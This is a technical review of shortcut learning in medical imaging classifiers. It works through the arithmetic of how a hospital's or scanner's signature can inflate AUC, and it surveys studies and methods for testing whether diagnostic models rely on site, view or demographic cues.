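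- The diseased image is from A and the healthy one from B. This has probability p(1 − n), and the model ranks the pair correctly.
- Both images are from the same hospital. This has probability pn + (1 − p)(1 − n), and the tie counts as half.
- The diseased image is from B and the healthy one from A. The model ranks the pair wrongly, which counts as zero.

Adding these up gives

AUC = p(1 − n) + [pn + (1 − p)(1 − n)]/2 = 1/2 + (p − n)/2

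The formula assumes that the model always identifies the hospital correctly. If it recognises images from A with rate a and images from B with rate b, and these rates are the same for sick and healthy patients, the AUC becomes 1/2 + (p − n)(a + b − 1)/2. The term a + b − 1 measures how well the model recognises the hospital, and p − n measures how strongly the hospital is associated with the disease. If either is zero, the AUC is 0.5.

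The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues shows roughly how large the effect is. The table applies the overall pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH to the test images.

| Hospital | Test images | Pneumonia rate | With pneumonia | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 8,388 | 34.2% | 2,869 | 5,519 |
| NIH | 22,062 | 1.2% | 265 | 21,797 |

Mount Sinai supplied 2,869 of the 3,134 images with pneumonia (91.5%) and 5,519 of the 27,316 without (20.2%). Ranking images only by the average pneumonia rate at their hospital therefore gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.915 − 0.202)/2, or 0.857. Zech and colleagues tested this kind of model and reported 0.861. The difference is probably because pneumonia was slightly more common in the test images than overall. The accuracy they report for Mount Sinai implies a rate of about 36% in its test images, and with that figure the same calculation also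 gives 0.861.

A signature can also be easy to detect but almost useless for diagnosis. A network separated Mount Sinai's ward and emergency images perfectly, but the wards supplied about 94% of the images with pneumonia and about 92% of those without. Predicting pneumonia from the department alone therefore gives an AUC of only 0.51.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues trained separate versions of the same type of network on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They tested each version on new images from those hospitals and on images from Indiana, which they did not use for training.

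| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network was hardly any better at detecting pneumonia within either hospital, although its pooled score of 0.931 looks like a large improvement. On Mount Sinai's images it scored 0.805, against 0.802 for the network trained only there. On NIH images it scored 0.733, slightly below the NIH network's 0.750.

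The improvement came from pairs with one image from each hospital, which make up about three-quarters of all pairs in the pooled test. The reported AUCs imply that the jointly trained network ranked about 98% of these mixed pairs correctly, and always ranking the Mount Sinai image above the NIH image would be right about as often. A model that did this, and ranked images within each hospital as well as the joint network did, would have the same pooled AUC as the joint network, 0.931.

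That match doesn't prove the network sorted the images by hospital, because other rankings can give the same AUC. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer at the NIH, yet it ranked about 89% of the mixed pairs correctly. It may have responded to real signs of illness, since Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, or to portable equipment and other traces of how staff took the images. Training on both hospitals raised the figure from 89% to 98%.

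At Indiana the jointly trained network scored 0.815, significantly less than its pooled score of 0.931 (P = 0.001). The 0.815 was still the best of the three scores there, although its 95% confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) because the collection has so few pneumonia cases. Training on both hospitals may therefore have helped a little at a new one. The pooled score was a poor guide to performance there because much of it came from comparing patients at two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates.

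### Changing only the pneumonia rate

Mount Sinai and the NIH differ in much more than their pneumonia rates, so the natural data are consistent with several explanations. Zech and colleagues therefore drew five artificial cohorts from the same two collections. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. In the table, "hospital alone" is the AUC from the formula above, assuming that the test images had the same proportions as the cohort.

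| Cohort | Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Internal test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two hospitals had equal disease rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as on new images from its own hospitals. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The two hospitals kept their own equipment, patients and labelling rules throughout, so those differences cannot explain why the internal score rose by 0.160 between the balanced cohort and the most extreme Mount Sinai one. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the networks learned to use the hospital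 an image came from to predict disease.

The networks used more than the hospital to predict pneumonia. In the most extreme Mount Sinai cohort, Mount Sinai supplied 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases and 9,010 of the 19,000 other patients, so the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.758. The network scored 0.899. If it had sorted the images by hospital first and then ranked the Mount Sinai images as well as the jointly trained network did, it would have scored about 0.90. The same calculation gives about 0.87 for the corresponding NIH cohort, where the network scored 0.849. The results seem to differ because pneumonia was harder to detect in NIH images or because the NIH labels were less reliable.

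The Indiana scores suggest that the shortcut can also do harm at a new hospital, perhaps because a network that can classify most of its training cases correctly by hospital learns less about the lungs. Indiana's images could also resemble one hospital's by chance and so receive misleadingly high or low scores. But the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for the internal gain. The confidence intervals for the most extreme Mount Sinai cohort (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap, and the P values compare each network's internal and external scores, not the Indiana scores with one another.

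### COVID-19 images and healthy images from different collections

In early 2020, few hospitals had published X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Researchers training detectors often took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from another, so an image's source almost perfectly predicted its diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) recreated this setup in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to find out what such detectors learn.

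DeGrave and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 network on each of two datasets and tested it on new images from the same dataset and on the other dataset, repeating everything five times. Dataset I combined 112,120 NIH images, all from before the pandemic, with 408 images that other researchers had gathered mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Of these, 312 showed COVID-19 patients. Dataset II, which was meant to be cleaner, combined 96,270 images from PadChest, collected at one hospital in Valencia, with 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from hospitals in the same region.

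| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

These averages are from the 2020 preprint. A model that recognised only the source would score above 0.999 on Dataset I and 1.0 on Dataset II, so the internal scores are not evidence that the networks could recognise COVID-19. The networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing when tested outside their own dataset. Collecting both kinds of image in one region did not help, because the Valencia collections still came from different hospitals and periods.

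The view could have been part of the problem. In the Valencia data, 58% of the COVID-19 images were AP, compared with 4.7% of the PadChest images. The formula for the hospital works for any feature with two values, so the view alone would give an AUC of 0.77 there. In Dataset I the relationship was reversed, with AP images making up 26% of the small COVID-19 collection and 40% of the NIH images. A network that learned from Dataset I to treat a PA view as a sign of COVID-19 would make systematic errors in Valencia.

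DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues in three ways. They began with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction by following the network's output as a reference image gradually changes into the real one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters marking left and right, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. They also highlighted arrows and other annotations, which appeared only in the images taken from publications.

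They then trained generative networks to make images without COVID-19 resemble the COVID-19 images, and the reverse. The networks made the lungs whiter or darker, as a radiologist would expect, so the data contained real signs of disease. The networks also added or removed the side markers and changed the brightness at the borders. The COVID-19 detectors usually assigned the altered images to the class they had been made to resemble, so the alterations covered most of what the detectors responded to.

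The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. Swapping the letters used as side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image from −13.86 to −0.01. This raised the probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. For the image with COVID-19, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still left a probability of about 99%. Moving the shoulders of a COVID-negative patient to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the log odds by about 6.5. Each change was larger than almost all of those from 1,000 random patches of the same size. These examples use individual images, so they show that markers and shoulders can affect the prediction, but not how often they decide it.

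DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether the external tests were harder. Images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected people have normal X-rays. They repeated the Valencia training counting only images in which a radiologist had noted possible COVID-19. The external AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74, still well below the internal AUC of 0.973, so this labelling difference explained little of the gap. Simpler networks did not close the gap either.

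Even a good external score would not have shown that the networks avoided shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict the patient's sex and the view, AP or PA, and these had AUCs of at least 0.949 even on the other dataset. If AP images were more common among COVID-19 patients in both datasets, a detector that relied on the view would pass the external test. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* similarly concluded that COVID-19 detectors had probably learned confounders and would do poorly on images from new sources.

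Some COVID-19 models have generalised much better. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later images from the training source and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on three outside collections, despite different patients and equipment. The internal AUC is far below the 0.99 of the shortcut-prone networks, but a lower score is plausible because some infected patients' X-rays don't show the disease.

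This model may have generalised better because of how the data were assembled. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks that each respond to one technical property, such as sharpness or contrast, and tested whether that property separated COVID-19 images from the others. Sharpness and contrast did so in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals, which were used for the 2022 model's three external tests. This rules out only the properties the researchers tested.

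### Adding cancer cases to a screening programme

Most people who attend breast screening are healthy, so a screening programme yields few cancers for training. Public collections of mammograms contain thousands, and adding them seems an obvious remedy. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested this with 5,997 screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador. Of these, 149 had findings suspicious enough to recall the woman for further tests. (The paper puts this at 1.29%, although 149 of 5,997 is 2.5%.)

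The extra cases came from CBIS-DDSM, which has 1,644 cases on scanned American film mammograms, and CMMD, a Chinese collection of digital mammograms from 1,775 patients. Neither includes normal screening exams, so all the healthy training images came from Newfoundland and every image from elsewhere was abnormal.

To make the images comparable, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues applied the display settings stored with each image, inverted the negatives, and rescaled every image to the same brightness range. They isolated the breast by removing the background and any letters and labels, and flipped right breasts to face the same way as left ones. The encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into an embedding, had already been trained on mammograms. They kept it fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, using the same settings each time. No patient appeared in both the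 training and test sets.

| Abnormal training cases | AUC on Newfoundland test images | 95% interval | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 0.686–0.785 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| With CMMD | 0.644 | 0.582–0.703 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| With CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 0.576–0.695 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| With both | 0.620 | 0.550–0.684 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The extra cases made the classifier worse in all three versions. At the same decision threshold, it missed 45% to 47% of the suspicious images instead of 34%. The drops in AUC were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.015, 0.005 and below 0.001). The researchers acknowledge that these P values are somewhat too low, because the test treated the four views from each exam as independent. They also stress that the loss grew as they added more collections, but the three lower scores are too close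 together to establish that trend.

To test whether the embeddings still identified the source, they trained the classifier to predict the dataset instead, keeping the encoder, image processing and augmentation unchanged. They balanced the batches so that the largest dataset could not dominate. The classifier correctly identified 99.7%, 98.8% and 100.0% of the images from the three datasets, and the mean AUC was 0.9998. Because the markers and background had been removed, the differences must have been within the breast or at its outline. Likely causes are film grain, detector noise, the contrast applied by each manufacturer, and differences between the women, such as breast density. Abnormalities may have helped the classifier identify the mostly normal Newfoundland images, but they can't explain how it separated the other two datasets, which contain only abnormal cases.

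Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues concluded that the extra cases had pushed the classifier towards detecting the source instead of the disease. Both conditions for a shortcut were present, but their supplementary test fits that explanation poorly. They tested each classifier on a mixed set, made by adding abnormal images from the outside collections to the Newfoundland test images. A classifier that relied on the source should do very well on this set, because every outside image is abnormal. If the researchers set aside a fifth of CMMD's patients for testing, as they did in Newfoundland, the set had about 355 outside patients and only about 30 Newfoundland patients with suspicious exams. Recognising the source alone would then give an AUC of about 0.96, or 0.75 if outside cases made up only half of the abnormal ones.

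The actual AUCs on the mixed sets were between 0.648 and 0.653, barely higher than on Newfoundland images alone. Unless the researchers added very few outside cases, the classifier cannot have relied much on an image's source, even though the source was almost perfectly predictable from the embeddings.

A simpler explanation may be that the outside cases displaced more useful ones from Newfoundland. Every training batch of 80 images contained 20 abnormal ones, so as CMMD and CBIS-DDSM images were added, fewer of the 20 came from Newfoundland. The outside images mostly showed obvious lesions, while the screening findings were subtle, so the classifier may have learned to look for the wrong kind of abnormality. Adding the same outside cases while keeping the number of Newfoundland cases in each batch constant would test this.

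### Differences in patients and labels

A model can score lower at a new hospital without having used a shortcut. *Deep Mining External Imperfect Data for Chest X-ray Disease Screening* (2020) trained each model on a single chest X-ray collection, so the model could not have learned to predict disease from differences between collections. When the models were tested on other collections, performance on six shared findings fell by at least 11 points for some pairs of collections. The collections had different sets of labels, and their images differed.

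In the study by Zech and colleagues, the network trained only on NIH images scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, a significant drop. Pneumonia may have been harder to tell from other problems in Mount Sinai's sicker inpatients, and the hospital's looser labelling rule may also have lowered the score. Zech and colleagues give both the patients and the labelling as reasons for Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate. They also point out that external scores can be better than internal ones, for instance when a model trained on unreliable labels is tested on clear examples chosen by a doctor.

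Differences in patients and labels can also create the shortcut. If one hospital's software labels doubtful cases as pneumonia and another's does not, the hospital predicts the label even when the patients are equally ill, and a network that learns this is copying a labelling habit. The balanced cohort of Zech and colleagues removed the association between hospital and label regardless of its cause, so it could not show how much of the original gap between 34.2% and 1.2% came from sicker patients and how much from looser labelling.

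A drop in performance on external data is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut on its own. Much better evidence comes from changing the association between hospital and diagnosis while keeping the hospitals the same, as in the five cohorts, or from changing a marker while keeping the patient the same. Test sets matched for patients and settings can also rule out some alternative explanations.

### Prevalence as legitimate information

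Some use of the hospital is defensible. A doctor who sees a faint shadow on an X-ray is right to suspect pneumonia more strongly in a hospital where a third of such patients have it than in one where 1% do. In terms of odds,

odds after the image = odds before the image × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Take a finding with a ratio of 5. With a pneumonia rate of 34.2%, the probability rises to 72%. With a rate of 1.2%, it rises to 6%. A model that gave both patients the same probability would be wrong about at least one of them.

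If a model will be used at the two hospitals that supplied its training data, recognising the hospital can make its probabilities more accurate. This benefit disappears when the model is used elsewhere. Zech and colleagues compared predicted and actual pneumonia rates, where perfect agreement would give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 for the network trained on Mount Sinai images and tested on NIH images, and 10.4 for the network trained on NIH images and tested on Mount Sinai images.

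This argument does not justify reporting the pooled AUC as a measure of diagnostic skill, because knowing the hospital can't help to decide which of two patients at the same hospital is ill. For doctors at Mount Sinai, the AUC would have been 0.805. The pooled AUC of 0.931 would matter only to someone sorting patients from both hospitals into a single queue.

Restricting a model to one hospital does not remove the problem either, as Zech and colleagues point out, because departments and scanners inside a hospital can serve patients with different rates of disease. The odds of pneumonia were 1.43 times higher on Mount Sinai's wards than in its emergency department. If a network has already raised its score for ward images, a doctor who then allows for the ward as well counts the same fact twice. A cue can also disappear without warning. If a software update stopped Mount Sinai's archive from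 storing emergency images as negatives, the model would lose one of its cues even though the patients had not changed. A hospital that wants the model to take account of local disease rates can adjust the model's probabilities using recorded rates, which staff can check and update.

Some shortcuts are common to nearly every hospital but still make a model less useful. Chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, often appear in the NIH images labelled with that condition. A network that detects the tube could score well at many hospitals, because doctors everywhere use this treatment. In an emergency department, it could miss the undiagnosed patients who need it most, because they don't have a tube yet.

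## Testing whether a diagnostic model uses the signature it encodes

A model's features can identify a hospital without affecting its diagnosis, and this may have been true of the mammography classifier trained with outside cancer cases. To find out whether a model uses a signature, researchers have to examine how its diagnostic output depends on the site.

In most networks, the last layer turns the embedding into a diagnostic score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results:

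score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where the z's are the features, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose an embedding has only two features, one that responds to fluid around the lungs and one that responds to detector grain. Patients with the same amount of fluid average (0.4, 5) at hospital A and (0.4, 1) at hospital B, so a site classifier can separate the hospitals by grain alone. If the diagnostic weights are (2, 0), grain has no effect and both groups average 0.8. If the weights are (2, 0.5), patients at hospital A score 2 points higher. On the log-odds scale, that multiplies the odds of disease by 7.4 for people who are equally ill.

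A shift like this can occur without a shortcut. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) probed 11 models on images of white blood cells from four scanners, with equal numbers of each cell type from every scanner. The probes identified the scanner with an average accuracy of 0.997. The results are consistent with each scanner shifting all its embeddings by a constant offset. A classifier trained on images from one scanner could not have learned to associate scanners with disease, but such an offset could still shift its scores on images from a second scanner.

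### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

Most methods for testing whether a model uses information it encodes were developed for patients' race, sex or age. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. They could also predict race from the features of disease-detection networks, and concluded that such networks were likely to use race in their decisions.

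Glocker, Jones and colleagues disputed that conclusion in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021). The figures here come from that preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2023 as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*.

They distinguish three situations, using the example of sorting objects by colour and by shape. In the first, the two tasks need entirely different features. In the second, they share features but weight them differently, so a newly trained last layer can recognise shape even though the colour classifier ignores it. In the third, both the features and the weights overlap, so solving one task partly solves the other. A probe fails in the first situation and succeeds in the other two, but shape could be a shortcut for colour only in the third.

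A failed probe is therefore more informative than a successful one. The diagnostic score is a weighted sum of the features, so if it differed between hospitals, a probe could use the same weights and do better than chance. A successful probe may simply reflect differences between the hospitals' patients. If one hospital has more pneumonia patients, even a perfect pneumonia detector's output would help predict the hospital.

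Glocker and colleagues tested the probe on 127,118 chest X-rays from 42,884 patients in the public CheXpert collection. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect 14 conditions, froze it, and trained a new last layer to predict race. They repeated this with a network trained only on White patients, one trained only on photographs and one with random weights. The table gives the AUC for separating each racial group from the other two.

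| Features from a network trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network had never processed an X-ray during training, so it could not have learned to use race for diagnosis, yet its features were as informative about race as the disease network's. For sex, three of the four networks had AUCs above 0.90. The untrained brain-MRI networks showed the same problem for scanners. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found demographic information in disease models for chest X-rays, eyes and skin. If nearly every model passes the test, it can't identify the models that use a shortcut.

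### Inspecting the direction that carries the diagnosis

Glocker and colleagues proposed looking at whether the attribute changes the diagnosis, in several steps.

They started with the test set. They set one threshold for the whole population, so that 20% of people without a label were wrongly given it. In CheXpert, this false positive rate among Black patients was about 3 percentage points higher for the "no finding" label and about 4 points lower for fluid around the lungs. They then resampled the test patients so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. The gap for "no finding" nearly disappeared, which suggests it came from the mix of patients. The gap for fluid remained, and the AUC for Black patients was also lower.

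Next they trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. This might improve disease detection if race or sex helped with diagnosis, but the AUCs hardly changed (0.86 against 0.87 for both labels). The joint network's AUC for predicting race was about 0.17 higher than that of the probe on the disease network, so the disease network had not extracted most of the available information about race. These results suggest that race adds little to diagnosis, though a disease network that already used race would not need the extra labels.

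Finally, Glocker and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the 1,024 features in the last layer before the output varied most. In the disease network, the first direction separated patients with and without disease, and plots showed no obvious grouping by race or sex. In the joint network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. They compared the groups along the disease direction with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Only one comparison between racial groups or sexes was statistically significant. However, the output scores for fluid around the lungs shifted for Black patients.

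They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that they could have missed weak associations. To test whether a model uses the scanner signature, researchers would resample patients until those on each of two machines had the same disease rates, ages and views, then compare the model's diagnostic scores for the two groups. The scores are a better test than the first few principal components, because the last layer can put weight on any of the 1,024 features. A difference in scores would show that the model responds differently to the two groups, but it could still come from unrecorded differences in how sick the patients are, or from labels that are less accurate for one group.

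### Training models that encode the attribute more or less strongly

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues varied how much a model encoded an attribute and measured how its errors changed. They mainly studied age, because it affects both disease risk and the image, so some use of it may be justified. They counted the model's use of age as a shortcut when it affected fairness without considerably improving performance.

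Their main experiment used NIH chest X-rays and the label for fluid around the lungs:

1. Add a second output that predicts age, and train both outputs on shared features.
2. Multiply the age output's influence on the shared features by a number λ. A positive λ makes the features more informative about age, and a negative one pushes age information out of them.
3. Train models with 25 values of λ, five times each, which gives 125 models.
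4. Freeze each model and train a linear probe for age. Its average error measures how strongly the model encodes age.
5. Measure how the model's errors change with age, and check whether models that encode age more strongly have larger gaps.

For step 5, they fitted one logistic curve of positive predictions against age for people with the condition and another for people without it. The *separation* is the average size of the two slopes:

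s = (|slope with disease| + |slope without disease|) / 2

If s = 0, the rates have no steady trend with age. Over a difference of Δ years, the odds of a positive prediction change by a factor of about exp(sΔ), so with s = 0.01 they change by roughly 10.5% per decade.

The researchers repeated the experiment after removing some patients. In one version they strengthened the link between age and fluid, so that patients with fluid were on average 11.2 years older than those without. In another they matched the ages of the two groups. The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's error and the separation. If a model uses age as a shortcut, this correlation should be negative, because a larger error means that the model encodes age less strongly.

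| Training data | Correlation | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Stronger link between age and fluid | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Matched ages | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The amount of age information the models encoded could not have distinguished these cases. Among models whose probes predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, separation averaged 0.0016 for those trained on matched data and 0.0384 for those trained on the stronger link. The odds of a positive prediction changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in the first group and 47% in the second. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that models can encode an attribute equally well but differ in how much they use it.

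The method also found a shortcut involving race in detecting enlarged hearts. It found none in a skin classifier's errors on acne, although acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average and the classifier was less sensitive in older people. Age information didn't seem to be the main cause of the lower sensitivity. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different at different ages, or that the labels may be less reliable.

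For scanners, the age output would become a scanner classifier, and the gap would be the difference in sensitivity and false positives between scanners. Step 2 would probably be the difficult part. Brown and colleagues warn that the correlation is unreliable unless λ produces a wide range of encoding. Rahbar found that even a network with random weights preserves nearly all the site information in a brain scan, so it might be hard to use a penalty to train models that encode little of it and still diagnose well. Small subgroups would also make the gaps noisy. The result applies to a way of training models on a dataset, so it can't show how strongly one finished model depends on the scanner.

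### Removing the attribute and measuring the loss

Training 125 large networks is expensive. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, worked with fixed embeddings instead. They used 230,697 frontal X-rays from a Boston hospital, 10 findings, 24 patient attributes and six foundation models. For each attribute, they predicted every feature from the attribute with a linear regression and subtracted the prediction. For an attribute with two values, this removes nearly all of the difference between the two group averages. They then retrained the diagnostic classifier:

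dependence = AUC with the original features − AUC after removal

Sex was the easiest attribute to identify, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered diagnostic performance by less than 0.001 on average. Removing race, which had an AUC of 0.83, lowered performance by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to identify, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The drop depended much more on how closely the attribute was associated with the finding than on how strongly the attribute was encoded. The size of the log odds ratio between attribute and finding explained 50.6% of the variation in the drop, and the strength of encoding added only 0.6 percentage points for the attributes with two values.

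If the same holds for scanners, the first step is to tabulate diagnoses by machine. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department, for instance, were easy to tell apart, but their pneumonia rates were so close that a model would gain little from using the department as a shortcut. Kim and colleagues did not test scanners or views, so this is an extrapolation.

A small drop in performance doesn't prove that the original classifier ignored the attribute. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could compensate by giving more weight to features correlated with the attribute. They also removed only linear information, and a small neural network could still identify sex and race from the altered embeddings, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. A large drop can also mislead, because subtracting heart failure removes visible signs of it, such as an enlarged heart. Subtracting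 the signature of a scanner used mainly for very ill patients would likewise remove signs of their illness.

A small loss also does not mean equal performance across racial groups. The AUC gap between groups averaged 0.069, and removing race from the embeddings reduced it only from 0.071 to 0.070 in the six models. Kim and colleagues think the gap mainly reflects differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they appear.

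### A Parkinson's classifier and the sites it can identify

Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024) studied scanner and site directly in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, whose subtitle includes the question of whether the disease classifier is "a secret site classifier". They used the same 1,880 brain scans from 41 sites as the group's earlier site classifier. Some sites were useful clues to the diagnosis because, for example, the OASIS collection supplied only healthy people.

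The Parkinson's network classified 74% of test scans correctly, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 64%. The researchers then froze it and replaced its last layer with a linear one. The modified network identified the scanner model, out of 19, for 79% of scans, the site for 71% and the patient's sex for 75%. The result for sex is weaker than it looks because 65% of the test scans came from men, and the network identified 92% of men but only 45% of women.

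These results show that the features contain information about the site. Souza and colleagues do not report a control with an untrained network, and Rahbar's results suggest that an untrained network might have done about as well.

They also ran a *mediation analysis*, which divides the link between a person's true and predicted diagnosis into an indirect part that passes through a third variable and a direct part that does not. The third variable here was the site or scanner that the probe assigned to the scan. Parkinson's disease was associated with site and scanner (P = 0.001) but not with sex (P = 0.676), so the researchers left sex out of the analysis.

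| Third variable | Direct effect | Indirect effect (95% interval) | Indirect share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 1.490 | 1.499 (1.118–2.002) | 50% |
| Scanner | 2.003 | 0.728 (0.460–1.138) | 27% |

The last column gives the effect through the site as a share of the two effects combined. Taken literally, about half of the link between true and predicted disease runs through the site.

This reading has a serious problem because the site the probe assigns and the predicted diagnosis come from the same features. Suppose a classifier had a single feature that responded only to real signs of Parkinson's in the brain. A site probe on that feature would assign people with low values to OASIS, where everyone was healthy, and people with high values to sites with many patients. The assigned site would then be associated with the predicted diagnosis even among people with the same true diagnosis,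 and the analysis could report a large indirect effect even though the classifier used no shortcut.

Researchers could avoid part of this problem by using the recorded site to test whether the classifier wrongly diagnoses Parkinson's more often in healthy people at sites that scanned mostly patients. They would need to compare similar people, because age and other differences between volunteers could also affect the error rates. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that site information was available and that using it would help the network on this dataset, but weaker evidence that the network used it.

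### From patches to whole-slide diagnosis in pathology

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hospital information in pathology foundation models affects the diagnosis of a whole slide. A slide is too big to process at once, so software cuts it into patches and a foundation model turns each patch into an embedding. A trainable network called an aggregator combines these into one embedding for the slide, which a small classifier uses for the diagnosis. The aggregator could in principle discard the hospital information in the patch embeddings.

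The researchers tested six foundation models and two aggregators on four tasks in skin, breast and lung cancer. Each task used slides from two hospitals. They kept the number of training slides fixed but changed the association between hospital and diagnosis, which they measured with Cramér's V:

V = √[χ² / (M × min(|Y| − 1, |H| − 1))]

where M is the number of slides, |Y| the number of diagnoses, |H| the number of hospitals, and χ² measures how far the counts depart from what independence would give. With two equally common diagnoses and two equally large hospitals, V is simply the difference p − n used earlier. If hospital A supplies 75 of 100 malignant slides and 25 of 100 benign ones, V is 0.5, and the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.75 on slides with the same mix.

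They trained classifiers at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 10 random training samples for each of five test folds. Hospital and diagnosis were unrelated in every test fold, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital would have a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Accuracy generally fell as V rose, and the fall was substantial for most combinations of model and aggregator. The classifiers therefore used hospital information in slide-level diagnosis when hospital and diagnosis were associated in the training data.

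Less varied training data may also cause part of the drop, because at V = 1 the training set has no benign slides from one hospital and no malignant slides from the other. Comparing errors on test slides that follow the training association with errors on those that contradict it would help separate the two explanations.

Carretero and colleagues summarised each curve of balanced accuracy by the area under it from V = 0 to V = 1. This score combines diagnostic ability with robustness, so a classifier that falls in a straight line from 90% to 50% scores 70, the same as one that stays at 70%. With the simpler aggregator, CONCH averaged 85.0 over the four tasks, KEEP 76.5, Virchow2 72.2, and the other three between 67 and 72. KEEP scored only 54.8 on Camelyon lymph nodes, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether KEEP relied on the hospital or was poor at finding tumours.

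CONCH and Virchow2 tied for the best median margin on the Camelyon patches of PathoROB, but here CONCH scored 79.1 on Camelyon slides and Virchow2 65.5. The two benchmarks used different image preparation, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to judge a finished classifier by its embeddings alone. The simpler aggregator did better for five of the six models, though its average advantage over all six was only 1.2 points.

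### Comparing pairs with and against the association

Another test needs no retraining. *DDxBasis* (2026) checked whether a classifier built on a fixed foundation model relied on the AP or PA view of chest X-rays. If a finding is more common in AP images, the test first computes the AUC for distinguishing AP patients who have the finding from PA patients who don't. It then computes the AUC for distinguishing PA patients who have the finding from AP patients who don't. The first comparison follows the association between view and finding, and the second goes against it. The result is the difference between the two AUCs.

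Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, that patients with the finding score 1.5 higher on average, and that the model adds 0.7 to the score of every image in the view where the finding is more common. The AUC is then 0.86 within one view, 0.94 for pairs that agree with the association and 0.71 for pairs that go against it, a difference of about 0.23 between the two kinds of pairs.

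The measured difference for the view was 0.225, with a 95% interval of 0.210 to 0.242, far above the limit of 0.05 that the researchers set before the test. Film rotation, the largest of the other effects, gave a difference of 0.046. Rotation leaves black corners in the image, so the researchers filled them in, reducing them from 4.6% of the film to 0.2%. The difference was still 0.051, so the classifier wasn't responding to the corners.

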